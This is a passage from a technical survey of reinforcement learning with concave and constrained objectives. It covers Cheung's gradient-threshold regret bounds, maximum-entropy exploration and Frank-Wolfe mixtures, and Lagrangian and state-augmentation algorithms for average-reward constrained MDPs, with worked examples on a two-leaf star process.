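Smaller steps make the episodes longer, but they also slow the gradient method's search for good weights, which adds regret per step of order T^(a−1). Regret from changing policies is of order T^(−a/2). The two are balanced at a = 2/3, where both are of order T^(−1/3). The usual choice for gradient descent, a = 1/2, would give a worse bound of order T^(−1/4), because the learner would change policy too often.

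With Q = L and Euclidean distance, the full bound is of order

L‖1‖D / T^(1/3) + L‖1‖D√(ΓSA) / √T.

Reducing the T^(−1/3) term by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times for a smooth reward. The guaranteed length of an episode at step 1,000,000 is about 71 steps when Q = L, a tenth of the 707 in the smooth example. In a large process, however, the learning term remains larger than the T^(−1/3) term until T exceeds (ΓSA)³, which is a million steps for ΓSA = 100.

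Smoothing the kinks in g doesn't improve the rate. Nesterov's technique, which Agrawal and Devanur used for bandits, changes g by at most about ηL and makes it smooth with β = L/η. The theorem for smooth rewards then gives a loss of order LD/√(ηT), ignoring K. For fixed D, this loss balances the smoothing error when η is about T^(−1/3), so the total loss is again of order T^(−1/3).

For distances other than the Euclidean one, Cheung replaces gradient descent with mirror descent, a more general method that includes Hedge as a special case. Its step size depends on T, so the learner runs it in blocks of 2, 4, 8, … steps, restarting it at the beginning of each. The rate in T stays the same.

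### Meeting targets

For the squared-shortfall reward with K targets, L is 2/√K, β is 2/K and ‖1‖ is √K in Euclidean distance. With Q = L, these combine so that K cancels:

√(βL) · ‖1‖^(3/2) = 2 and L‖1‖ = 2.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is therefore of order D√(ΓSA)/√T, regardless of the number of targets. This is also UCRL2's rate for a single scalar reward.

The cancellation comes partly from how the reward measures failure. It averages the squared shortfalls over the targets, so one outcome can miss its target by a lot while the average stays small. Suppose some occupancy measure meets every target, so that opt = 1. A regret of 0.01 then means a root-mean-square shortfall of 0.1, which with 100 targets could be a shortfall of 1 on a single target and none on the others.

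For the squared shortfall, a regret of order 1/√T guarantees a Euclidean distance to the target set of order T^(−1/4). Maximising minus the distance itself gives a better guarantee, of order T^(−1/3), even though that reward has a kink at the edge of the target set and so falls under the slower theorem. With the squared shortfall, the learner may still approach the targets faster than T^(−1/4), because the weights shrink as it gets closer and the proof doesn't use this.

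### Protecting the worst outcomes

Cheung's fairness objective is the sum of the κ smallest coordinates of the average, so it puts a weight of 1 on each of the κ worst outcomes and 0 on the rest. The smaller-coordinate score is the special case with two outcomes and κ = 1. Neither is smooth, so neither has a finite β.

If distance means the largest coordinate difference, L = κ. Raising every coordinate by 0.01 raises the score by 0.01κ, and no other change of that size does more. In this distance ‖1‖ = 1, however many outcomes there are. The learner updates the weights multiplicatively, as in Hedge, and keeps their sum at κ. The regret is of order

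κD / T^(1/3) + κD√(ΓSA) / √T.

Dividing the score by κ turns it into the average of the κ worst outcomes and removes the factor κ from the bound. The bound depends on the number of outcomes K only through logarithms.

### A threshold that changes, and the missing lower bound

The threshold could also depend on the start of the episode, for example Q = τ^a, where the exponent a is positive or negative. Cheung tried this with all three update methods and found no improvement in the bounds.

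In the proof for smooth rewards, episodes last about τ^((1+a)/2) steps, so there are about T^((1−a)/2) of them. Policy changes add total regret of order T^((1−a)/2), and outdated weights add regret of order T^((1+a)/2). If a is not zero, one of these terms is larger than √T.

A growing threshold could still help on particular problems. In the star with the smooth reward that includes w₁ + w₂, a threshold of order t^(1/3) would make visits last about t^(2/3) steps. When the learner knows the process, this schedule reduces the loss to order T^(−2/3).

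The proof does not capture this because it drops a gain from the early part of a visit when it replaces −θ_τ·v* by the larger φ̃. At first, the learner is at the leaf with the higher weight and earns more than v* would under the frozen weights. Later that leaf gets ahead, and the learner loses by staying, which roughly cancels the earlier gain.

For rewards with kinks, Cheung left open in 2019 whether some problem forces regret of order T^(−1/3). His lower bound for the star only rules out rates faster than 1/√T, and a learner that knows the star can achieve 1/√T. So the slower rate could be unavoidable when a learner has to learn and balance at the same time, or it could be due to a weakness of the algorithm.

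Later work on average rewards with constraints, which correspond to a kinked g, suggests that the slower rate comes from the algorithm. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2022) achieved total regret of order √T in weakly communicating processes with a computationally inefficient method, and T^(2/3) with an efficient one.

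Cheung also didn't know whether the factor √β is necessary, since he knew of no lower bound for online Frank-Wolfe that involves β. He expected better bounds to be possible in unichain processes, where the learner could estimate the best occupancy measure and follow the stationary policy derived from it. He thought the analysis would still need an assumption about how quickly each policy's state frequencies converge.

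## Concave objectives over how often states are visited, 2018 to 2026

Cheung's regret bounds concern the average outcome of one long run. A parallel line of research, which began in 2018, instead applies the concave reward to a policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy visits each state on average over many possible runs. Researchers call this problem convex or concave-utility reinforcement learning.

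### Maximum-entropy exploration

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proposed that a learner in an unknown process should visit all states as evenly as possible before it has any reward to pursue. If x(s) is the share of time a policy spends in state s, the entropy −Σ x(s) log x(s) measures evenness. It is concave in the shares and largest when they are all equal.

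However, entropy is not a concave function of the policy, because averaging two policies' action probabilities can reduce it. Hazan and colleagues show this with a six-state example similar to the following one. A learner moves left or right twice and ends in one of three states, depending on how many times it went right. One policy goes right first with probability 1/3, then goes right with probability 1/2 if it started left and always if it started right. This policy and its mirror image each reach every end state with probability 1/3. Averaging their action probabilities in every state gives a policy that reaches the end states with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8, which has lower entropy.

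They therefore average the shares instead, using the Frank-Wolfe method. The learner keeps a weighted mixture of policies and repeats four steps.

1. Run the mixture for many episodes to estimate the shares x(s).
2. Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the objective at those shares. For entropy, this is −log x(s) − 1, so the states that the mixture visits least earn the most.
3. Use an ordinary planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal policy for this reward.
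4. Add the new policy to the mixture with weight η, and multiply the weights of all earlier policies by 1 − η.

The learner follows the mixture by drawing one policy at the start of each episode and keeping it until the end. The mixture's shares are then exactly the weighted average of its policies' shares.

For a β-smooth objective, the usual Frank-Wolfe recursion applies, with an added term for errors in planning and estimation. If those errors are small enough and the step size η is proportional to ε/β, the objective comes within ε of its best value after about (β/ε) log(1/ε) rounds.

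Entropy is not smooth, because its gradient is infinite at a state that is never visited. Hazan and colleagues replace log x(s) with log(x(s) + σ). This makes β equal to 2/σ and changes the entropy by at most Sσ, where S is the number of states. To keep that change below ε, σ has to be about ε/S, so β is about S/ε and the method needs about S/ε² rounds.

Learning the process requires many episodes. For a smooth objective, each round takes about (β/ε)² episodes to estimate the shares, for a total of β³/ε³. Planning costs less per round because the learner keeps its transition counts when the reward changes. With A actions per state and later steps discounted by a factor γ, the total for entropy is of order

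S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)²) + S³/ε⁶ episodes,

up to logarithms. When the last term dominates, halving ε takes 64 times as many episodes.

The experiments used two small control tasks and a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with neural networks as policies. In each task the entropy rose over the rounds, and Ant reached more distinct positions as the mixture grew. The only baseline was an agent that acted at random.

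Much of the computation goes into running each new mixture to see which states it visits. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids these runs with an eigenvector-based algorithm that seeks a policy whose long-run state distribution has high entropy. In deterministic grid worlds, the algorithm explored about as well as methods that estimate visit frequencies from runs.

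### Expected and realised frequencies

Drawing one policy per episode gives the right share of visits to each state on average, but possibly not in any single episode. Suppose a learner tosses a coin once to choose between two rooms and stays in the one it picks. Its expected shares have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two states, but its realised shares have an entropy of 0 in every run.

If the learner repeats this for several runs and pools the visits, the expected entropy of the pooled shares approaches the entropy of the expected occupancy measure as the number of runs grows. After two runs it is 0.5 bits, because half the time both runs end up in the same room. It rises to about 0.92 bits after ten runs and about 0.99 after 100.

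In Cheung's problem, the learner has only one run and must visit both rooms during it, so randomising once between policies doesn't work. For someone collecting data from thousands of simulated episodes, only the pooled data matter, so the expected shares are a reasonable objective.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that researchers usually optimise the score for infinitely many runs, although in practice they care about a finite number. A policy that is optimal for one objective can be suboptimal for the other. The paper focuses on a single run and examines what kinds of policies that case requires.

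A small example shows why the learner may need to remember its history. In a three-step episode, the learner starts in the left or right room with equal probability, moves to the hall, and then chooses a room for the third step. If it chooses the room it hasn't visited, it spends one step in each of the three places, and the realised entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A policy that uses only the current state and the time can't always do this, because its choice in the hall can't depend on where the learner started. Whatever probabilities it uses, the learner returns to its starting room in half of episodes on average. The realised entropy in those episodes is only 0.92 bits, so the expected entropy is 1.25 bits.

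With infinitely many runs, memory doesn't help in this example, because a policy that tosses a coin in the hall has an expected share of 1/3 for each place and already reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Mutti and colleagues for the general point that the two objectives can require different classes of policies.

In principle, a learner can maximise the expected score of a single run by adding the run's visit counts to the state. The score then depends only on the final enlarged state, so an ordinary planner can be used. But the number of enlarged states can be enormous. With ten original states and 100 steps, a run can end with about 4 trillion different combinations of visit counts.

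### What a reset changes

In an episodic problem, the environment returns the learner to a starting state after each episode. This removes the trade-off, which arises in one long run, between balancing outcomes and limiting the time the learner spends moving between states.

If the learner in the two-leaf star returns to the centre after every ten steps, it spends one step of each episode moving to a leaf and nine steps there. It therefore spends 10% of its steps travelling, whether it changes leaves every episode or visits the same leaf 100 times in a row. Changing its weights after every episode wastes no additional steps, so the learner doesn't need a gradient threshold.

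Travel still takes up steps, but the benchmark includes them. For ten-step episodes, the best occupancy measure also assigns 10% of steps to travel, whereas in one long run the benchmark includes no travel and the learner can approach it only by switching less and less often.

Resets also remove the problem of multiple recurrent classes. From a fixed starting distribution, each policy for a finite episode has exactly one expected occupancy measure, and each feasible occupancy measure has a policy that produces it, provided that policies can depend on the time step. Moves that can't be undone within an episode also become harmless. If a learner can leave state A but not return, it can still stay in A for half of its episodes and leave at once in the others.

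If the learner follows a fixed mixture for n episodes, the difference between the realised and expected averages typically shrinks like 1/√n, so a coin toss before each episode balances the outcomes in the long run.

### Entropy in one long run

Cheung applied Toc-UCRL2 to entropy without resets. As in his NeurIPS experiments, the average outcome is the realised share of visits to each state.

Since entropy isn't smooth, he uses the smoothed version of Hazan and colleagues, divided by log S. The learner knows the outcome vector for every state, so it doesn't have to estimate the outcomes. With the Frank-Wolfe update, the regret on the smoothed entropy is then of order

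D/√(σT) + D√(ΓSA)/√T,

up to logarithms, with D and Γ as in his general bound. A smaller σ makes the objective closer to the true entropy but lets its gradient change faster, so the learner has to change policy more often.

The smoothing error is at most Sσ. Setting σ = 1/(S^(2/3) T^(1/3)) makes both this error and the factor 1/√(σT) equal to (S/T)^(1/3), so the regret on the true entropy is of order

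D(S/T)^(1/3) + D√(ΓSA)/√T.

The learner needs to know T to choose σ, although it can start with a guess and double it each time the number of steps reaches the guess. The T^(−1/3) rate is the same as for rewards with kinks, but in a large process this term may not dominate the error until T is very large. With 100 states, five actions per state and ten possible next states per action, the learning term is larger until T is about 12 million, ignoring logarithms.

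Cheung notes that this result isn't directly comparable with that of Hazan and colleagues, who discount later steps and evaluate the expected distribution. He also reports their sample complexity in time steps, but they measure it in episodes in their theorem.

Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019) studied a related problem called active exploration, in which the learner also maximises a concave function of how often it visits each state-action pair. According to Cheung, they assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that every stationary policy mixes, meaning that its state frequencies settle quickly from any starting state. In the star, staying at whichever leaf the learner reaches violates the mixing assumption. Their method for smoothing the objective also depends on how quickly policies mix, and Cheung didn't see how to extend his approach to it.

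### A game between two learners

Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) considered an adversary who picks a new convex criterion for every episode. The learner's total loss is the sum of these criteria, each applied to the occupancy measure of that episode's policy. This is online convex optimisation over the polytope of occupancy measures, except that the learner has to estimate the polytope. The earlier impossibility results for adversaries do not apply because they concern functions of the average over the whole run, whereas these losses add up over episodes.

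If the criterion stays fixed, a learner with low regret in this sense also gets a good mixture by drawing one of its policies at random. By Jensen's inequality, this mixture does at least as well as the policies do on average.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, gave a general recipe that covers much of this work. They adapted a method of Abernethy and Wang (2017), in which two online learners play a game. Written for a concave reward, it uses the Fenchel identity to turn the problem into

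max over x of min over θ of g*(θ) − θ·x.

A "policy player" picks the occupancy measure x to maximize this value, and a "cost player" picks θ to minimize it. For any fixed θ, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −θ(s, a). If the players' average regrets after n rounds are at most ε_n and δ_n, then the average occupancy measure has an objective value within ε_n + δ_n of the best. The proof is essentially the one for Agrawal and Devanur's dual algorithm, with policies in place of arms.

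The solution is the average of the policies found for a changing sequence of rewards. Despite the title, a single fixed reward isn't enough, even if the learner knows the best θ. A fixed reward always has a deterministic policy that maximises it, but when the objective is entropy, some processes have no optimal deterministic policy.

Different choices for the two players give familiar algorithms. If the cost player uses the gradient at the average so far and the policy player always finds the best policy, the result is Frank-Wolfe, and hence the method of Hazan and colleagues. Zahavy and colleagues trace the same procedure back to a 2004 paper by Abbeel and Ng on apprenticeship learning, where a learner tries to match an expert's occupancy measure. When the objective is squared distance, the reward for each state-action pair is the expert's share minus the learner's. Abbeel and Ng's other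 algorithm, which reoptimises the weights of all earlier policies in each round, is also a form of Frank-Wolfe and converges faster.

The policy player doesn't have to solve each problem completely. Zahavy and colleagues show that UCRL2 can follow the changing rewards directly, and that it finds a mixture within ε of the best value after about D²S²A/ε² steps, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the allowed failure probability. In their analysis, solving each problem separately to increasing accuracy takes at least about 1/ε³ samples.

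The 1/ε² result assumes that the cost player knows the true occupancy measure of every policy. If the learner has to estimate it from fresh runs each time, the total goes back up to about 1/ε³. Zahavy and colleagues conjectured that reusing old data would bring it down to 1/ε².

The guarantee also concerns the average of the policies' long-run frequencies, which can differ from the frequencies the learner experiences while switching between policies. In the star, the mean of the long-run averages from staying at leaf 1 and staying at leaf 2 is ideal. A learner that switches between these two policies as soon as the weights change falls well short of that mean, as in Cheung's example with a threshold of zero. Zahavy and colleagues mention Cheung's gradient threshold but don't use it.

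They also found that two popular algorithms, GAIL and DIAYN, optimise the same objective in opposite directions. The objective measures how much several policies differ in the states they visit. GAIL makes a learner imitate an expert by minimising it, which is a convex problem. DIAYN maximises it to find a diverse set of skills. That isn't a convex problem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that DIAYN finds the best set.

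### Learning with many states

A mixture can contain thousands of policies, and storing them all is impractical when each is a neural network. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) shows how to improve a single policy gradually instead. The learner computes the gradient of g at the policy's current occupancy measure, treats it as an ordinary reward, and uses the usual policy gradient formula to find the direction in which to change the policy. The learner has to recompute the reward after each change.

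Most theoretical work on such methods assumes that the learner can already evaluate every action accurately and so doesn't need to explore. Lin and colleagues credit Moreno and colleagues (2025) with an algorithm that explores in a principled way, achieves near-optimal regret and needs about 1/ε² episodes. It stores a separate estimate for each state and action, so it is limited to small problems.

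Lin and colleagues extended this kind of guarantee to processes with many states. They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

p(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. The learner then has to estimate only the entries of M, however many states there are. Episodes have a fixed length H, and the objective is a sum of smooth concave functions, one for the occupancy measure at each time step. Their algorithm, OCUPO, repeats these steps.

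1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Estimate M by regression on the observed transitions.
3. Estimate the policy's occupancy measure, and use the gradient of the objective there as the reward.
4. Estimate the value of each action under this reward, working backward from the last time step. Add a bonus for actions whose features are rare in the data.
5. Multiply the probability of each action by an exponential function of its estimated value, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

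The transition formula also makes step 3 manageable. To calculate how often the policy visits a state at one time step, the learner needs only M and the average of the features φ at the previous step.

One version of OCUPO estimates these averages from fresh episodes in every round. It needs about 1/ε² rounds with about 1/ε² episodes each, or about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total. A second version runs one episode per round and reuses all the earlier ones. Because the earlier episodes come from different policies, it uses regression rather than a simple average to estimate which features the current policy would produce later in an episode from each state, working backward to the start. This reduces the total to about 1/ε² episodes, as Zahavy and colleagues had hoped for small problems, but restricting the learner to a limited class of policies adds an error. A third version achieves the same rate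 when the learner knows φ but not ψ.

The analysis requires that the reward for a state-action pair depend only on the frequency of that pair, or of a small group of pairs. Entropy meets this condition, but a concave function of a few average outcomes usually doesn't, because the weight on each outcome depends on all the pairs that contribute to that outcome. So the theorem doesn't cover most of the rewards in Cheung's model, even with resets.

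The experiments used 40-step episodes in two grid worlds, one with four rooms and 104 free cells and the other an empty 9-by-9 grid. The learner had to spread its visits evenly, divide its final positions among three target cells, or match a heart-shaped distribution of final positions. Both main versions made progress on all three tasks. When Lin and colleagues gave each version 50,000 episodes on the first two tasks, the one that reuses data had the lowest regret. But they didn't retune the other version for each batch size or compare OCUPO with any other concave-utility method.

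The three-target task depends on scoring expected frequencies. Its score is −Σ(1 − x_k)², where x_k is the probability of ending at target k. A policy that ends at each target a third of the time scores −4/3. A single episode ends in one cell, so its realised score is at most −2.

These experiments don't test the theorem's bound, which is far too large to be informative for these problems. The bound contains the fifth power of the number of features φ, which is about 12 billion for the 104 features in the four-room grid. It also contains β², and β is 10⁸ in the entropy task because the smoothing constant is 10⁻⁸. The experiments also took the learner's features from the true transition matrix, which a learner in a new environment wouldn't have. Lin and colleagues leave problems without a fixed episode length to future work.

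## Long-run constraints and budgets in Markov decision processes, 2019 to 2026

A budget for a whole run limits the learner's average resource use per step. In 2019, Cheung extended the bandit knapsack model, in which play stops when a resource runs out, to Markov decision processes. The learner starts with bT units of each of K − 1 resources for a run of T steps.

He turned this into a problem with a concave reward. If r is the average reward and c_k is the average use of resource k, the learner maximises

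g(r, c) = r − (2/b) · max_k (c_k − b)⁺,

where (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The factor 2/b depends on how much reward extra resources can buy. Let OPT(b) be the best average reward in the linear program over occupancy measures when the allowance is b per step. With an allowance of b + η, the best plan earns OPT(b + η). A learner with only b per step could follow that plan for a fraction b/(b + η) of the time and use nothing for the rest, so

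OPT(b) ≥ OPT(b + η) · b/(b + η).

Since OPT(b) is at most 1, this gives OPT(b + η) ≤ OPT(b) + η/b. Overspending by η therefore adds at most η/b to the average reward, while the penalty subtracts 2η/b. The net loss is at least η/b, so a learner with low regret on g can't have overspent by much.

Suppose b is 0.25 and the only useful action earns 1 and uses 0.26 units on average. An extra unit then adds about 3.85 in reward, just under the limit of 1/b = 4, and the penalty is 8 per unit.

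The learner must always be able to avoid using resources, so Cheung assumes that every state has a null action with no reward and no resource use. Unlike skipping a round in a bandit problem, taking the null action may move the learner to another state, with probabilities the learner has to learn.

The penalty has a kink at c_k = b, so the slower 2019 rate for non-smooth rewards applies, and the total regret is of order T^(2/3). The run may also stop early. If use up to time t exceeds bt by at most order T^(2/3), the budget lasts until about that many steps before the end, and each remaining step could give a reward of at most 1. For a fixed b, Cheung's full bound is of order KD·T^(2/3) + KD√(ΓSAT), and he expected that further work could remove the factor K.

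Budgets must be proportional to T because the Lipschitz constant of g is 1 + 2/b. With a budget of √T, b would be 1/√T and the bound would exceed the largest possible reward. Bandit algorithms can handle much smaller budgets, but they need a rough estimate of the optimal value, which they can get from a small number of random plays. In a Markov decision process the learner can't sample actions freely, and Cheung left this estimation problem open.

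Brantley and colleagues (2020) studied concave rewards, convex constraints and knapsack budgets in episodic problems, where resets remove the need to travel between distant states.

### Constraints when every policy mixes

Many applications let the learner exceed a limit for a while as long as the long-run average complies. Let c(s, a), between −1 and 1, be the cost of taking action a in state s minus the allowance per step, so that the constraint requires an average c of at most 0. Let J* be the best average reward that a stationary policy can achieve under this constraint. Over T steps, regret is T·J* minus the total reward, and violation is the total of c.

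Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, give the example of a sensor that sends packets over a wireless channel. The sensor should deliver as many packets as possible while keeping its average power use below a limit. A good policy may wait to send until the channel is clear or the queue is long.

Most of their monograph assumes an ergodic process, in which every policy keeps visiting every state and the state frequencies under each policy settle quickly. The learner can then estimate the transitions, solve an optimistic version of the linear program, and follow the resulting stationary policy until the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles, as in UCRL2. The learner needs no history-dependent weights because the policy already balances reward and cost.

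The learner also plans with a safety margin that shrinks like √(log t / t). Over the whole run, these margins add up to about √T, enough to cover the estimation errors, and they reduce the reward by a similar amount. The learner therefore has regret of order √T and no violation in total, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint with enough slack. The monograph proves the same rates for a method that plans with a randomly drawn plausible process instead of an optimistic one.

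This rate also holds when the reward has kinks. According to a comparison in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022) achieved regret of order √T in ergodic processes for any Lipschitz concave reward with convex constraints. This supports Cheung's expectation that processes with a single recurrent class would allow better bounds.

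### Two algorithms from 2022

Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) also considered weakly communicating processes. They assumed that some stationary policy is optimal and has the same average reward and cost from every starting state.

Their efficient algorithm divides the run into blocks of H steps and solves a linear program for each block. Even an optimal long-run policy can earn less than H·J* in a block that starts in a bad state. The shortfall is at most the policy's span, which is the most that the starting state can change its expected total reward over the long run. The linear program also lets the cost exceed its limit by a similar amount in each block. Over T/H blocks, these losses add up to order T/H. Longer blocks reduce them but increase the losses from learning. With blocks of about T^(1/3) steps, regret and violation are both of order T^(2/3).

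A second algorithm improves both to √T by limiting how much the head starts can differ within a plan. These limits make the planning problem nonconvex, and Yu, Bae and Lee note that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. So from 2022 on, the open question for this class was whether an efficient algorithm could achieve √T.

### Strong duality without a convex set

A standard way to handle a constraint on the average of c is to choose a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and maximise the average of r − λc, which is an ordinary scalar problem. The maximum, D(λ), is at least J* for every λ ≥ 0, because the average of c is at most zero under any policy that satisfies the constraint, so subtracting λc cannot lower that policy's average. Strong duality means that D(λ*) = J* for some λ* ≥ 0.

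For unichain processes, strong duality follows from linear programming. In a weakly communicating process, the occupancy measures that stationary policies achieve may not form a convex set, so the usual proof fails. In May 2026 Yu and colleagues proved that strong duality still holds for weakly communicating processes with finitely many states and actions.

In the two-leaf star, for example, suppose that staying at leaf 1 for a step earns 1 and has c = 1, staying at leaf 2 earns 0 and has c = −1, and moving earns 0 and has c = 0. The learner can then spend no more time at leaf 1 than at leaf 2, so the best average reward is 1/2. Stationary policies that keep switching get arbitrarily close to 1/2. With a multiplier of 1/2 on c, staying at either leaf is worth 1/2 per step and moving is worth 0, so D(1/2) is also 1/2.

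In general, the achievable measures include every point of the polytope except some boundary points that are not corners. The learner can approach the constrained optimum through interior points, as it does in the star by mixing in the uniform policy. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier the objective is linear, so a corner maximizes it. The constrained problem and the Lagrangian problem therefore have the same values as on the full polytope, where linear programming duality applies.

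If some stationary policy satisfies the constraint with slack ρ, meaning its average c is −ρ or lower, then the optimal multiplier λ* is at most 1/ρ. This is because the policy's average reward minus λ* times its average c is at least λ*ρ, and that quantity can't exceed D(λ*), which equals J* and is at most 1. Apart from fluctuations of order √T, a learner can therefore collect more reward than T·J* only by violating the constraint, and each unit of violation adds at most 1/ρ. In Cheung's knapsack problem, the null action gives a slack of b, so the bound is the familiar 1/b.

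### Why a changing price leads to T^(2/3)

Yu and colleagues use duality to analyse a learning algorithm that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint. They assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features, so the number of states can be large. The algorithm works in blocks of H steps and keeps the multiplier fixed within each block. At the end of a block, it adds the block's total cost times a step size η to the multiplier, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 2/ρ.

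Block boundaries again cause a loss of order T/H. The price follows online gradient descent with T/H updates, and each gradient can be as large as H, because a block can accumulate that much cost. With the best step size, the price learner's regret is of order

H · √(T/H) = √(HT).

The two losses are equal at H = T^(1/3), where both are T^(2/3). Blocks of about √T steps would bring the boundary loss down to √T but raise the price learner's regret to T^(3/4). Updating the price more often within a plan doesn't help either, because every new price changes the value of every state and makes the old plan obsolete.

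Cheung's algorithm involves a similar trade-off between adjusting the weights and following a plan long enough for it to work. For processes with linear features, the T^(2/3) rate was still an improvement on the best previous efficient algorithm, by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023), which had regret and constraint violation of order T^(3/4).

### Adding the violation to the state

In September 2026 Yu and Lee, now with Bae, found an efficient algorithm that achieves √T when the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. It has no separate price. Instead, the learner adds the accumulated violation z to the state. It starts at z = 0 and adds c(s, a) after each step, rounded to a fine grid. The planner then maximises the total of the shaped reward

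r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the new value of z. The function Φ is a Huber potential, which is flat, then quadratic, then linear:

- Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0,
- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W,
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) for z > W.

The slope of Φ acts as the current weight on cost. It is zero while the learner is within its limit, rises steadily as violations accumulate, and stays at Λ = 2/ρ once z exceeds W.

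Over a run the potentials cancel in pairs. The potential after one step appears with a minus sign, and the same potential appears with a plus sign in the next step. Since Φ(0) = 0,

total shaped reward = total reward − Φ(final z).

If Φ(z) = z²/100, for example, three steps with costs 1, 1 and −1 change the shaped reward by −0.01, −0.03 and +0.03. The sum is −0.01, which is −Φ(1), regardless of the path z takes from 0 to 1.

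This example uses the star with the rewards and costs above, a learner that already knows the process, and T = 10,000. Staying at leaf 2 gives ρ = 1, so Λ = 2. The algorithm sets W and H to √T = 100, so Φ(z) = z²/100 up to z = 100. At the start of each block, the learner plans the next 100 steps.

| Block | Starts at | Steps at leaf 1 | Travel steps | Steps at leaf 2 | z at the start, at the move and at the end |
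|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaf 1 | 61 | 2 | 37 | 0, 61, 24 |
| 2 | leaf 2 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 24, −25, 24 |
| 3 | leaf 1 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 24, 73, 24 |

Later blocks repeat the last two rows. The learner makes only one trip per block because a second would waste two more steps, and a temporary surplus or deficit within a block is not penalized. At the end of each block, z is near 25, where the slope of Φ equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier of 1/2. After 10,000 steps, the learner has earned 4,912 out of a possible 5,000, with a total violation of 24.

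This policy depends only on the enlarged state and the position in the block. On the original three states it depends on history, because whether the learner stays at leaf 1 or leaves depends on the costs so far. Its memory also has to grow with T, because with blocks fixed at 100 steps, the learner would spend 2% of its time travelling in any longer run.

Cheung's learner has to be prevented from reacting too quickly to new weights. Here the planner can predict how each action will change z, and therefore the price, so it can account for future price changes from the start. The shaped reward is a fixed function on the enlarged state space, so the learner doesn't have to follow a changing objective.

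### Why the potential is rounded and then straight

The Huber potential caps its slope at Λ, which keeps shaped rewards bounded and estimation errors manageable. With a purely quadratic potential, the slope would keep rising with z, and a single step could have a very large shaped reward.

The rounded part of Φ limits the effect of random fluctuations. Even if a policy's average cost is 0, its total cost over H steps fluctuates by about √H. If Φ had a sharp kink at zero, this noise could raise its expected value by order √H per block. With H = √T, the loss over all blocks could reach T^(3/4). Because the slope of the rounded part changes by at most Λ/W per unit, the expected increase is only of order ΛH/W. When W = H, this is a constant per block, so the total over √T blocks is of order √T.

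The learner doesn't have to estimate how z changes, because it knows the costs. Every use of an action in a state improves the same transition estimate, whatever the value of z. The algorithm adds an exploration bonus for rarely used actions and limits how much the estimated value can vary between the original states at the same z. With high probability, these steps give

regret + Φ(final z) ≤ order √T.

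Since Φ is never negative, this bounds the regret. The proof uses duality again to bound the violation. The learner can gain at most 1/ρ in reward per unit of violation, while for large z the potential rises by 2/ρ per unit. The difference limits the final z to order √T. Cheung's penalty of 2/b works the same way, because it is twice the most that an extra unit can be worth.

The regret bound is also proportional to S²A, a worse dependence on the size of the process than UCRL2's S√A, and it contains the square of the optimal policy's span for the cost.

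### What √T implies for the penalty reward

For one constraint, the total regret on Cheung's penalty reward is

regret + (2/b) · (violation)⁺.

If regret and violation are both of order √T, so is this total, and the regret per step shrinks like 1/√T. Under its assumptions, the new theorem therefore shows that T^(−1/3) is not a barrier for a linear reward with one penalised constraint, a question Cheung had left open. The inefficient algorithm of 2022 had already implied that a learner doesn't need more data than this faster rate allows, and the new result shows that an efficient algorithm can achieve it.

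The assumptions are much stronger than Cheung's. The learner must know T, the slack ρ, and the span of an optimal policy for both reward and cost. Rewards and costs must be known and deterministic, so the learner only has to learn the transitions. Cheung's general algorithm needs none of this, and it works for any Lipschitz concave reward. For example, the new theorem doesn't cover a reward equal to the smallest of several unknown averages.

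The theorem also assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists and has the same averages from every starting state. This excludes the star, where every such policy that reaches both leaves loses time to travel. But in the run above, the algorithm's planner loses only about √T on the star when given the process. In that example, at least, the assumption seems necessary only for the proof.

The learner could use the same theorem to meet a hard budget for one resource if it planned with an allowance that is smaller than b by order 1/√T. Resource use is never negative, so if the final total is within bT, the budget never runs out earlier. If the assumptions still hold for the tighter constraint, the smaller allowance would reduce the total reward by order √T for a fixed b.

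A direct extension to several resources needs one coordinate of z for each, so the number of enlarged states grows exponentially with the number of resources. Yu, Bae and Lee cite a 2021 algorithm by Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues for episodic knapsack problems that also tracks budgets in the state. Its regret is of order √T, but its running time is exponential in the number of constraints.

Even with one constraint, the method is efficient only in the sense that it runs in polynomial time. The grid for z has up to 4T^(3/2) points, and planning takes about S²A·T^(5/2) operations in total, which is 10 billion times S²A for T = 10,000. For processes with linear features, the fine grid also makes value estimates harder to control, and the best rate the paper derives for its method is again T^(2/3).

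Yu, Bae and Lee tested the algorithm on a chain of eight states where the most rewarding policy violates the constraint. Over 32,000 steps and ten runs, it had lower regret and violation than the price-based algorithm from May. The efficient algorithm of Chen, Jain and Luo earned more than the benchmark, but its violation grew in proportion to time. It used blocks of only seven steps and allowed some excess cost in each, so this run is weak evidence of how it behaves over much longer horizons. The simulations left out the constants and logarithms in the exploration bonuses. The new algorithm's regret and violation still grew more slowly than T when its bonus was up to ten times smaller.

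### Violations that can't cancel

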